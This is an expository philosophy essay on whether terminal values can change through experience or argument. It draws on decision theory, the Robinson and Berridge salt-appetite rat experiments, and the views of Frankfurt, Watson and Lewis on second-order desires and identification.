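# Second-order desires and value change: can terminal values be revised by experience or argument?

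## What it means for a value to be terminal, and for it to change

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, rather than as a way of getting something else. A value change is a change in at least one terminal value. Writers in moral psychology and in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, disagree about how such changes happen, and some doubt that they happen at all.

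Suppose a devout priest has spent half his life celibate and in the service of God. In middle age he begins to read widely in history, science and biblical criticism. Over some months he loses his faith, and he no longer wants to serve God. Did he lose a terminal value?

He may have wanted to serve God only as a means. Perhaps he wanted to be happy, to help people and to understand the universe, and as long as he believed in God, a life of service seemed the best way to do all three. If so, he stopped wanting to serve God when his reading ended his belief, but his deeper aims didn't change.

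Or he may have had an end that was too vague to act on until he filled it in. Many of the largest aims in life start out this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the examples of success in a career and loyalty to friends, which people want without being clear what either requires. Until they work that out, they have little to reason from when they look for means. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses the example of Aramis, a transport system pursued in France during the 1970s and 1980s, in which passengers would punch in a destination and ride there without stops or changes. A commuter might say that someone should build it, but no supplier could bid on a part, because the description leaves open what there is to build. Richardson (1986), in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argued that people can rationally specify even the ends they value solely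 for their own sake. On this reading, the priest always wanted something like a life given to what is greater than himself. The Church gave him one way to specify that end, and his books led him to another.

Or he may simply have lost a terminal value. He used to want to serve God for its own sake, and now he does not.

### Desires and what they rest on

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one thinks likely to bring it about. Rival theories identify desire with a tendency to take pleasure in the thing, with its seeming good, with one's attention being repeatedly drawn to reasons for it, or with a role in learning from reward. The choice of theory affects when the priest's change took place. If he kept working for the Church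 as readily as ever for a year after the work stopped giving him pleasure, he still wanted to serve God during that year on the action-based theory, but not on the pleasure-based one. On most views, though, a person can have a desire without feeling it or acting on it at the time. The priest wanted to serve God even while he was asleep, so if he doesn't feel that desire for an afternoon, his values have not yet changed.

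Desires also differ in what they rest on. An instrumental desire is a desire for a means to something else one wants. A realizer desire is a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants. For example, a person who wants to be civil may want to hold her tongue because, at that moment, staying silent is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to, or an instance of, something else it wants. A derived value is one that an agent has because of deeper wants together with beliefs about how to serve them.

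A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and for its usefulness. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The priest might have served God for God's sake and also for the company of his parish. The terminal part of such a desire is whatever would remain if its object stopped being useful.

The distinction between first-order and second-order desires is easily confused with the one between terminal and instrumental desires, but they are different. A first-order desire is about anything other than one's own desires, such as the desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire, such as a smoker's desire to be rid of the craving. Second-order desires are usually no deeper than others, though the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that the capacity for them makes someone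 a person may suggest that they must be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drunken reveller disturbs someone's sleep. The sleeper wants to yell at him, but also wants not to act on that desire, most likely because yelling could bring rocks through the window. This second-order desire is merely instrumental. The priest, halfway through his crisis, might badly want to go on wanting to serve God. That could be a terminal value, or he could just be afraid of losing his home and income.

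### Preferences and the lottery ticket

Decision theorists mostly speak of preferences, which compare options. If I strongly want my father to be healthy and only slightly want clean laundry, then I prefer his health to clean laundry, all else being equal. Theorists usually require preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness means that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people's preferences are often incomplete, sometimes because their ends are vague. For example, a priest who wants to give his life to something greater than himself may have no settled preference between a monastery and a field hospital.

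If an agent's preferences are regular enough, a utility function can represent them by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When the agent does not know which outcome an act will have, the act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose someone holds out two lottery tickets and lets you keep one. Each has a one in a thousand chance of winning a prize worth 100 on your utility scale, and a losing ticket is worth 0. The expected utility of either ticket is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so you are indifferent. Then you learn that the ticket in the left hand is the winner. Its expected utility rises to 100 and the other ticket's falls to 0, so you now prefer the left one. The utilities of winning and losing are still 100 and 0. Your preference between the tickets changed only because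 your beliefs did.

By contrast, someone who already knows that the left-hand ticket wins might lose all interest in money. The utility of the prize for this person drops from 100 to 0, and the preference for the left-hand ticket disappears. This is a change of value, because every belief has stayed the same. An onlooker who saw only which ticket each person reached for could tell that a preference had shifted, but not why.

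More ordinary cases divide in the same way, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences show. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she stops thinking so. A person who tires of one brand of mustard and comes to prefer another need not have learned anything new about either. Some economists would still look for something she had learned, since standard rational choice theory attributes every change of preference to learning, according to Dietrich and List's *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011).

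If serving God was a means, the priest is like the person who learns which ticket wins. His case differs from the tickets, though, because losing a belief can also leave someone with a terminal value he can no longer act on. Suppose he concludes that there is no God and wishes that there were. He has stopped trying to serve God because he thinks there is nobody to serve, but he still wishes he could. He has lost the terminal value only if he would be indifferent to serving God even supposing that God exists. One could ask him to imagine that his faith came back. If he says he would not care about serving God, the value has probably gone. If he says he would gladly return to the altar, that is some evidence that he never lost the value, though not conclusive, since renewed faith might create the desire afresh.

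### Two senses of "fundamental"

The decision-theoretic counterpart of a terminal value is a fundamental preference, which can mean two things. In one sense, a preference is fundamental when no other preference grounds it. Grounding is a non-causal kind of determination. If you want to win and believe the left-hand ticket is more likely to win, that desire and belief together make it the case that you prefer that ticket, much as the position of the pieces on a chessboard makes it the case that the king is in check. In the other sense, a preference is fundamental when no other preference justifies it. If someone asks why you prefer the left-hand ticket, you can cite your desire to win. If they ask why you want to win, and keep asking about each further preference you cite, you will eventually reach one that you can't justify by citing another.

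In a mind that works well, the two senses pick out the same preferences, but otherwise they can pick out different ones. Suppose the priest's love of incense sustains his preference for celibacy over marriage, although he has no belief that connects incense with celibacy. Another preference then grounds his preference for celibacy, but none justifies it, which looks like a small failure in his reasoning.

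The content of a preference also does not show whether it is fundamental. One priest may want to obey God because he wants to do good and believes that God commands what is good. Another may want to do good because he wants to obey God and believes that God commands it. Both want the same two things, and for years nobody could tell them apart. But if both lose their faith, only the first keeps his reason for doing good.

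These definitions are harder to apply to the vague end. Suppose the priest decides that a life given to something greater than himself means nursing the sick rather than praying. His new preference for nursing does not follow from the vague aim plus some belief about the facts, because that aim was compatible with either life. By the strict definition he has therefore gained a fundamental preference, which counts as value change just as losing or reversing one does. Yet he could reasonably say that he wants what he has always wanted. Whether his values have changed depends in part on how finely one describes the end. The question is harder to settle because thinking about one's ends has no clear criterion of success, and people often cannot tell when they have finished.

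### Causes of a change and reasons for it

Whatever changed in the priest, what caused the change is a question for psychology. It is a separate question whether anything gave him a reason for the change, and the answer bears on whether the change was justified.

Philosophers of action distinguish between reasons that justify an action, reasons that motivate it, and reasons that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government's real motive may be that people within it have invested in a low-sugar drinks firm. In another of the entry's examples, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, the fact that he believes in it explains what he does, and nothing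 justifies it. Extending the distinction from actions to desires is a further step, because it is disputable whether anything can count in favour of wanting something for its own sake.

News about the winning ticket both causes you to prefer that ticket and justifies the preference, which is a derived one. Information can also change a terminal value, but without justifying the change. An outgoing man who is fond of parties might receive a letter telling him that someone he loved has died, and afterwards have no wish for company. The letter gave him no evidence that parties are duller than he had supposed, and he has not found a better means to some deeper end. So when someone stops wanting a thing after learning something, it does not follow that only a belief about means has changed.

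Terminal values can also arise without any reasoning. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a young child whose mother's presence often comes just before a dry bottom and a full stomach will tend to start wanting her presence for its own sake. Simple association produces this desire, whether or not the child notices that the mother is useful.

The priest's books could have acted on him in either way. An argument against the existence of God may have given him a reason to abandon his belief and every preference derived from it. Or months of solitary reading and poor sleep may have worn away his wish to serve, with the arguments themselves contributing little. He might sincerely cite the arguments in both cases.

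### The questions that follow

The most basic question is whether anyone's fundamental preferences ever change, or whether a patient enough observer could always trace the difference to new beliefs. If they do change, the next question is what part desires about desires play. This includes whether the priest's wish to go on wanting to serve God has any authority over his fading desire to do so, and how decision theory could represent a preference among preferences. Another question is whether argument or experience can change what someone wants for its own sake. Experience also raises the practical problem of how to choose beforehand when it will alter what one cares about. Finally, there is the formal question of how the rest of a person's values should adjust once one of them has changed.

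It is also unclear whether a rational agent would let any of this happen. If the priest had foreseen where his reading would lead, should he have left the books shut, judging by the values he held at the time? Some ways of changing a person's values seem acceptable and others do not, so we need a test of legitimate change. Two further questions are which values, if any, the priest would keep however much he learned and reflected, and how much experiments on people and on language models can settle.

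## Whether fundamental preferences ever change

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) made the best-known argument for treating fundamental preferences as fixed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when people's behavior changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes before concluding that tastes have changed.

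To make this work, they assumed that people's tastes are for more basic goods, which they called commodities, rather than for purchases such as records, heroin or jackets. On their account, a household produces these commodities from its purchases, time and skills. The money and time needed to produce a commodity can change while the taste for it stays the same. For example, someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more appreciation out of an hour's listening than a novice does. Because appreciation now takes her less time and money to produce, she consumes more of it, and an onlooker might think that her taste for music had grown.

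With heroin, the cost of the commodity, euphoria, goes up instead, because each use reduces the user's capacity to produce it later. Suppose a dose yields ten units of euphoria at first and only five after some months, so each unit costs twice as much. A user who then settles for four units needs 0.8 of a dose, less than he used to take. But a user who is less sensitive to cost might cut back only to eight units, which takes 1.6 doses. His use rises while his euphoria falls, even though he likes euphoria as much as he always did. Stigler and Becker concluded that insensitivity to cost makes heroin addictive, whereas people commonly assume that the addiction causes the insensitivity.

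In fashion, the commodity is social distinction. A man who wanted a jacket with shoulder pads in the 1980s may not want the same jacket now. Perhaps he wanted distinction all along, and the jacket no longer provides it. Distinction is also scarce, so when his neighbours gain some by adopting a new style, he loses some and has to spend more to keep his place.

Stigler and Becker held that it is useful to treat tastes as stable, and they admitted that this could not be proved directly. This is a weaker thesis than the claim that nobody's terminal values change. They thought economists had used changing tastes as an excuse to stop looking for explanations. That could be true even if some people, such as the priest who lost his faith, do stop wanting something for its own sake.

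### Turning every change into news

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe and reject a more general strategy for explaining such changes away. The strategy is to describe the options finely enough that the agent can have fixed preferences over them, and then to treat the original, coarser options as gambles over the fine ones. Any shift in preference between the coarse options can then be explained as a response to new information about their outcomes.

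*A model of non-informational preference change* describes a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Following the strategy, we could say that a career in business was always a gamble over many possible lives, some of which he would look back on with satisfaction and others with regret. On this account, his preferences over those lives never changed, but he learned from the crash that regret was more likely than he had thought.

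In an informal version of this argument, a person's terminal values are whatever he does not want changed or lost, so any value he was content to let change must have been instrumental all along. For example, someone's views about how to organise society may change over his lifetime, and he may think that they should. On this account, those views were never his terminal values. He terminally valued something more basic, such as a standard for how his political views ought to develop.

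This reply has two weaknesses. Even if we accept the definition, it implies only that people do not want their terminal values to change, and values can change against a person's wishes. The priest may have wanted to keep his desire to serve God and lost it anyway. The definition is also questionable, because a person can want something for its own sake without wanting to go on wanting it. A man may crave a cigarette for its own sake while wishing that he didn't.

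In a related version, happiness is the only terminal value. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream and now prefers vanilla wanted enjoyment both times and has changed her mind only about how to get it. That may be right about ice cream, but if we say the same about art, friendship and religion, nearly everything people argue about becomes instrumental by definition. We also still have to explain why different things now make her happy.

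### What the redescriptions cost

Stigler and Becker complained that appeals to changing tastes were ad hoc. The philosopher Bradley (2009) replied in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that keeping tastes fixed requires supposing that various underlying beliefs have changed, and that these suppositions may be just as ad hoc as changes of taste and no better supported by evidence. In the businessman's case, for example, nobody asked him before his flight how likely he thought he was to regret his career.

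Dietrich and List add that many real changes do not seem to fit the pattern that information-driven changes must follow. To learn from the crash in the standard way, the businessman must already have been aware of each of the detailed lives that now matter to him and given each some probability. Learning also tends to go in one direction, since it rules possibilities out, so it is hard to use it to explain why someone would switch back and forth between two preferences as his surroundings change.

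Their most telling example is a man fighting alcoholism who refuses to enter a bar. He prefers not to drink, but he expects that once he was inside, the appeal of the wine would reverse this preference. If he expected only to learn something useful about wine, he would have no reason to stay out.

A defender of fixed fundamental preferences could explain these cases with fewer changes of taste by describing the options even more finely, so that wine in a bar and wine at home count as different options. Dietrich and List reply that the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of options, which is not a plausible picture of anyone's mind.

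In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) offer a different kind of reply, based on the view that preferences are mental states realised by the brain. Heroin, sleep deprivation and injury all interfere with the brain, and so do ordinary parts of life such as growing up and pregnancy. It would be surprising if none of these ever altered a fundamental preference, and they can do so without giving the person any new premise to reason from.

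This reply won't persuade an economist who uses "preference" as shorthand for patterns of choice. It also doesn't show that heroin changes the user's tastes, because Stigler and Becker could agree that the drug changes the brain and say that it does so by reducing the capacity for euphoria. To show that his taste had changed too, we would need evidence that he would now give up more of everything else for the same amount of euphoria. Childhood is a better case for Strohmaier and Messerli. A six-year-old with no interest in romance may well be very interested in it at sixteen, and it is hard to name a fact she has learned, or a commodity she already wanted, that would explain the change.

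### The letter

Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing man who loses his taste for company after a letter tells him of a death. This case is harder because he does learn something. They hold that the letter changed a fundamental preference, because the change did not come about through his reasons.

Perhaps, though, he only ever went to parties to feel cheerful, and he now expects that they won't cheer him up. In that case, his preference for parties was derived, and his belief about them has changed. We could test this by convincing him that he would enjoy the party as much as ever. If he then wants to go, the explanation was right. If he is convinced but still doesn't want to go, his loss of interest wasn't due to doubts about whether he would enjoy it.

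A defender of fixed preferences might also reply that the man always had a conditional preference, for company when he is not grieving and for solitude when he is. He might even have predicted before the letter came that a death would affect him like this. But predicting that one will want something is different from already wanting it on that condition. A young man may correctly predict that he will be stingy in old age without now having any preference for being stingy then. If the man's taste for company returns unaided when his grief lifts, that is some reason to think it was suppressed rather than lost.

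### Whether any preference is fundamental

All of this assumes that people have fundamental preferences, which Bradley questions in a 2017 book. He was responding to the economist Ken Binmore, who counted a preference as intrinsic only if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley points out that we want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy in many circumstances, but not if others would envy us enough to kill us. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream, he says, depends on beliefs.

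Bradley may well be right if he means that no preference survives all possible information, but a preference can be fundamental without being that robust. The man's taste for company could be fundamental, in that it rested on no other preference, even though a letter ended it.

A stronger reading of the doubt is that every preference rests on others. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that the chain of supporting preferences would then have to be endless or circular. An endless chain won't fit in a finite brain, at least if the brain has to store each preference separately. A circular chain is possible but strange. Suppose someone prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money. Asked why she prefers thought to money, she cites her preference for philosophy over finance. It would be more natural for her to say that she just prefers thought to money, as people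 often say about their tastes. A woman may prefer the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5 because she spent happy hours with a second-hand book as a child. Those hours caused her preference, but she doesn't like the smell as a means to something else.

The argument about circles is the weaker half of this reply. Some philosophers think that beliefs can support one another without resting on a foundation, and they could say the same about preferences. But this would not help anyone who thinks that tastes are fixed. Even if our attitudes have no foundation, we can still distinguish changes that begin with a belief from changes that begin with a desire. Bradley does so, and has proposed a formal rule for updating after either kind.

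### Salt-deprived rats

An experiment on rats shows that a want can reverse without any new information about its object. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted twelve rats with tubes that led into their mouths. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the rat received a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. Over at least 50 of these pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

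The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. At the next test, on day 13, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it and began to grasp, sniff and nibble it within a few seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before, and almost none in the third lever. They tasted the salt solution again only afterwards, and responded with signs of pleasure about 40 times as often as on previous days. By day 18, after they had had free access to salt, the salt lever had lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since day 13.

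The result extends beyond levers. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier studies in which salt-deficient rats sought out a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt, before they had tasted any salt while deficient.

This is difficult to explain as learning about means. The rats knew that the lever meant salt and that salt was disgusting, and nothing had happened to contradict either. Robinson and Berridge also cite experiments in which salt-deficient rats failed to perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. These experiments count against the explanation that the rats were born believing that salt relieves a deficiency and that the drugs made them aware they had one, because rats with such a belief should have acted on it in those experiments too.

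Robinson and Berridge's own model fits better with the view that the rats had a fixed value that depended on the state of their bodies than with the view that their values changed. In simplified form, a cue's pull is its learned value plus the logarithm of a number, κ, that reflects the animal's current state. In the training state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. Suppose that the salt lever's learned value is −2. If salt deficiency raises the logarithm of κ to 5, the lever's pull becomes +3, even though the rule is the same and only the animal's state has changed. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) similarly treats the reversal with a single utility function that takes the body's condition as an input.

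Food is more pleasant when we are hungry and warmth when we are cold, but nobody says a person's values change at every meal. Salt is a more dramatic case because it goes from bad to good. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), a taste of salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level when their sodium was normal, and produced peaks of activity when they were deficient. Still, the reversal is regular, depends on something experimenters can measure, and largely undoes itself when the body recovers. These are good reasons to say that the rats had one conditional value throughout.

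The experiment is therefore strong evidence that not every shift in wanting comes from information, but weak evidence that terminal values change. It also concerns a fairly primitive kind of wanting. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean the pull of a cue, which can draw people toward things they would not choose on reflection.

### What evidence could decide

The problem with conditional values is that they can explain away any apparent change in preference. If the rats always wanted salt on condition that they were deficient, we could equally say that the businessman always wanted to give his life to charity on condition that he had survived a plane crash, and that the priest always wanted to serve God on condition that he had not read too much biblical criticism. No choice by either man could refute these descriptions, because we can add a new condition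 whenever a choice doesn't fit.

They differ from the salt case in what they allow us to predict. Someone who knows how salt appetite works can predict what a rat will do in a state it has never been in, then put the rat in that state and take it out again. Nobody could have found the businessman's supposed condition in him before the flight. If psychologists discovered that survivors of near-disasters reliably turn to charity, and that something already in their minds explains it, the conditional description would become more plausible. Reversibility is a useful but inconclusive clue, because a later change can undo a real change of values, and some conditions, such as being past puberty, never lapse.

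The informational explanation is easier to test. If a person's preference changed because of a belief, then removing the belief should restore the old preference, unless the new one no longer depends on that belief. We should also be able to identify the belief by asking the person or by looking for other changes in their behavior. If the businessman's estimate of his future regrets is the same as it was before the crash, and he gives his money away anyway, it would be unreasonable to insist that he must have learned something.

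Sometimes, though, there is no further fact to discover about whether a preference has changed. In Dietrich and List's theory, preferences change as different features of the options come to matter to the agent. They concede that the theory can be restated so that preferences stay fixed and the agent's view of the options changes. Someone who cannot tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white is indifferent between them. If he later notices the difference and comes to prefer one, we can say that he has acquired a preference, or that he always preferred one kind of drink to the other but has only now learned to tell them apart. Dietrich and List think the choice between the two versions is partly up to the observer, although psychological evidence may support one of them by showing what goes on in the agent's head. If the two versions also agree about that, and about what he would order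 in every café, they differ only in how they use the word "preference".

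## Desires about desires

Second-order desires could bring about value change, since someone who wants to have different values has a motive to acquire them. They could also hinder it, as the priest's wish to go on wanting to serve God might have done. In either case, we need to know whether a second-order desire has any special authority when it conflicts with a first-order one.

Modern discussion of this question began with Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt used "will" narrowly, to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or that would move them if they acted. If someone wants both to work and to nap, and lies down, their will is the desire to nap, even if they firmly intended to work.

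Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting it to be one's will. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug. He wants to feel some real inclination to take it, not just the sensations that go with craving. But he doesn't want to take it, and he might lock the drug away before trying to acquire the desire. Injecting him with the drug now might satisfy none of his desires.

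The physician has a second-order desire but not what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires. He must already want to concentrate, whereas the physician need not yet have any desire for the drug.

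Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions, rather than second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person. He called a creature with desires but no such volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. One objection, found in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person. Frankfurt admitted in a footnote that his use of the word "person" was somewhat arbitrary. The distinction between wantons and creatures with second-order volitions is useful even if we call wantons persons.

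Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. That desire always loses, and he feels that a force other than his own has moved him. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he has no stake in which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug freely, but that his will is not free because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. As Scanlon puts the point, it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

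These cases concern which desire a person acts on, rather than which desires he has. Suppose the unwilling addict gets through an evening without the drug, still craving it. He has had the will he wanted, but he wants the same things as before. His values would change only if he lost the craving. Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* accordingly distinguishes the freedom to change what one cares about from Frankfurt's freedom of the will.

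### Why the higher desire should count for more

People naturally take the unwilling addict's side against his craving. Frankfurt explained this by saying that when the addict forms a second-order volition, he identifies himself with his desire to refrain and withdraws from his desire for the drug. But a second-order volition is itself a desire, so forming one gives the addict a third desire in addition to his two conflicting ones. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why this third desire should determine which of the other two he identifies with.

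The problem gets worse when second-order desires conflict. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, imagines Sharon, who smokes marijuana and thinks she would be a better mother if she stopped. She wants to be rid of the desire to smoke, but once she is addicted she also wants to keep it. She could form a third-order desire about which of these second-order desires should prevail. But Watson's question applies to that desire too, and to a fourth-order desire about the third.

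Even without a conflict, a second-order volition can be a poor guide to which desires someone identifies with. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, reports an objection by Michael Bratman and David Velleman that such a volition may come from depression or ennui. A depressed man may want his desire to stay in bed to determine what he does, and be appalled by this when he recovers.

### Frankfurt's replies

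Frankfurt offered several accounts of how a person can stop at some order of desire without being arbitrary. A good test of these accounts is the case of a woman who has joined a sect. For a year its leaders keep her short of sleep, praise her whenever she speaks coldly of her sister, and hide her sister's letters. She still misses her sister, but she now wants to be rid of that longing, and she wants it not to move her to call her. The leaders deliberately produced this second-order volition.

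In 1971 Frankfurt appealed to decisive commitment. He wrote that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and she has decided that no further question remains. Watson replied that this is just a refusal to go on asking. The woman in the sect illustrates his point. The leaders trained her to be decisive, so she may consider the question entirely closed, but that doesn't show she has answered it well.

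Frankfurt later conceded, in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), that his notion of decisive commitment had been terribly obscure, but he denied that stopping had to be arbitrary. As Peeters explains, he compared it to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures and gets the same total on checking could go on checking forever, but she stops because she has found no conflict between her results and expects none. Similarly, a person who has no conflict or doubt about a higher-order desire can decide in its favour wholeheartedly, and the decision makes the desire fully her own.

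This is an improvement, because it gives her a reason to stop. But repeated checks are good evidence only if the method of checking is sound. A girl whose teacher told her that seven eights are 54 will get the same wrong answer every time. The woman in the sect checks her wish to be rid of her longing against her other attitudes, which the leaders have also shaped. She finds no conflict, but we would expect that whether or not the wish deserved her trust. The comparison is also incomplete, because a column of figures has a correct total whatever anyone gets on checking it, and Frankfurt didn't identify anything equivalent for desires.

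In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt turned to satisfaction, which he defined as a state of the whole mind consisting in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This stops the regress, because an absence of restlessness is not another desire and so doesn't need approval from a higher-order one. But it does badly on the test. The woman's new wish will count as fully hers if the leaders do their work thoroughly enough to leave her satisfied with it, but not if they do it clumsily and leave her uneasy. Peeters argues that satisfaction is too weak a condition for personhood and fits poorly with Frankfurt's own emphasis on people being active.

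A defender could say that critics are asking Frankfurt for something he never meant to provide. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* suggests that those who complain about missing normative foundations often overlook his aim, which was to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. Frankfurt was also untroubled by the idea that other people might have produced someone's will. In the 1971 essay he imagined that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and held that both people might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. So he could say that the woman's wish is now her own, however she came by it.

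That is a coherent answer to whose wish it is, but it doesn't tell the woman whether to act on the wish, which she would need to know if she learned what the leaders had done. Nor can she simply reject every desire that other people instilled in her, since her parents instilled many of them. Counting orders of desire won't settle which kinds of influence make a change of values illegitimate.

### Valuing as judging good

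Watson's own view is that a person values what she judges to be good. He gave the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good in injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway.

A person can also have a persistent desire for something they see no value in. Watson contrasted a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks sex is worthwhile but that abstinence will give him a more fulfilling life. Only the celibate thinks he gives up something of value by abstaining.

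For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, describe as making for a good and defensible life. He thought Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People usually begin by asking which action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. If the addict judges that he should refrain, his reasons for refraining are also reasons to want to act on his desire to refrain. His second-order volition follows from that judgement, so it doesn't give the desire its authority.

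Watson also argued that judgements are special because a principle is no longer one of your values once you sincerely repudiate it, whereas you may go on having a craving that you repudiate. You can reject some of your principles only from the standpoint of others that you keep, and rejecting all of them at once would leave you with no standpoint.

Watson's account lets us detect some kinds of manipulation. He described a man whose upbringing left him still averse to divorce, though he sees no justification for staying married. The aversion may come with feelings of guilt, but it isn't one of his values. If the sect's leaders gave the woman only an aversion of this kind, she could notice that she can't defend it. But if they also changed her judgement, she will sincerely defend it, and on Watson's account she now values being free of her sister.

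Judging something good may not be enough for valuing it, though. Watson himself later accepted that a person can wholly embrace an activity because it is thrilling, while thinking that something else would be better. Conversely, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) quotes Michael Stocker's observation that people in despair may see all the good there is to achieve and have no desire to pursue it. Michael Smith responded that someone who judges an act desirable either has a motive to do it or is irrational. If Smith is right, despair disrupts the link between judgement and desire but does not show that there is no link.

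### Valuing as desiring to desire

In the same symposium, David Lewis defended a different account, on which to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict who wants his high but wants not to want it doesn't value it. He values sobriety if he wishes he desired it more, even if he has little desire for it now. Lewis thereby explained valuing without appealing to a prior judgement that something is good.

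In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, reprint) distinguishes what people value from what is a value, which he defines as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The main condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing vividly and thoroughly what it would be like if the thing were so. Someone who wishes he wanted a monk's life would have to imagine the cold mornings and the same forty faces at every meal, as well as the singing. If he would then no longer wish to want that life, it fails Lewis's test for being a value, although he values it now. People can therefore be wrong about values, even though the theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology.

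Frankfurt's physician is an awkward case for the simple formula because he desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to say he values it. A defender of Lewis can reply that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake, whereas the physician wants it only as a means to helping his patients. Third-order desires are easier to deal with. On Lewis's definition, a third-order desire is a desire to value something, so a person who has one wishes her values were different. This makes clear which order counts as valuing, but it doesn't show that second-order desires deserve to prevail.

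Another objection concerns the structure of value judgements, which vary both in how confident a person is and in how important she takes the matter to be. A woman might be certain that politeness matters a little, but only half convinced that the suffering of insects matters enormously. Smith considers representing her confidence by the strength of her second-order desire, and importance by the strength of the first-order desire she wants to have. He sees no reason to prefer this to the reverse. He adds that a strong second-order desire would tend to override a weak one, whatever the strength of the desires they were about. The woman's view about politeness would then regularly override her view about insects, however much she thought was at stake.

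The two accounts differ in how they describe despair. A man who no longer wants to see his friends may wish that he did, and then both Watson and Lewis can say that he still values their company. If his despair deepens until he no longer wishes for the desire, Lewis has to say that he has stopped valuing their company. Watson could say that he still values it if he still judges it good, but only by treating his lack of desire as a failure caused by his condition. Watson's description seems better if the man's interest returns as soon as he recovers. If it never returns, it is less clear that his judgement is more than a memory of what he used to care about.

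### When the higher desire is worse

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway slave means stealing from the slave's owner. His conscience torments him, and he sets out to report Jim. But when he meets two armed men who are looking for runaways, he can't do it, and he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

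We can read Huck as wanting to be rid of his sympathy for Jim, or at least wanting it not to move him. His desires then have the same structure as the unwilling addict's. He has two conflicting first-order desires and a second-order volition in favour of one, but he acts on the other. Yet most readers are glad that Huck acts on his sympathy.

Watson's account also identifies Huck with his conscience. Huck absorbed his principles from the people around him, but unlike the man in the divorce example, he hasn't rejected them. If asked in a calm moment, he would say that turning Jim in was right. Watson was describing what people value rather than what is valuable, so he could consistently add that Huck's values are bad. But then Huck's judgment that something is good doesn't show that his sympathy should yield to it.

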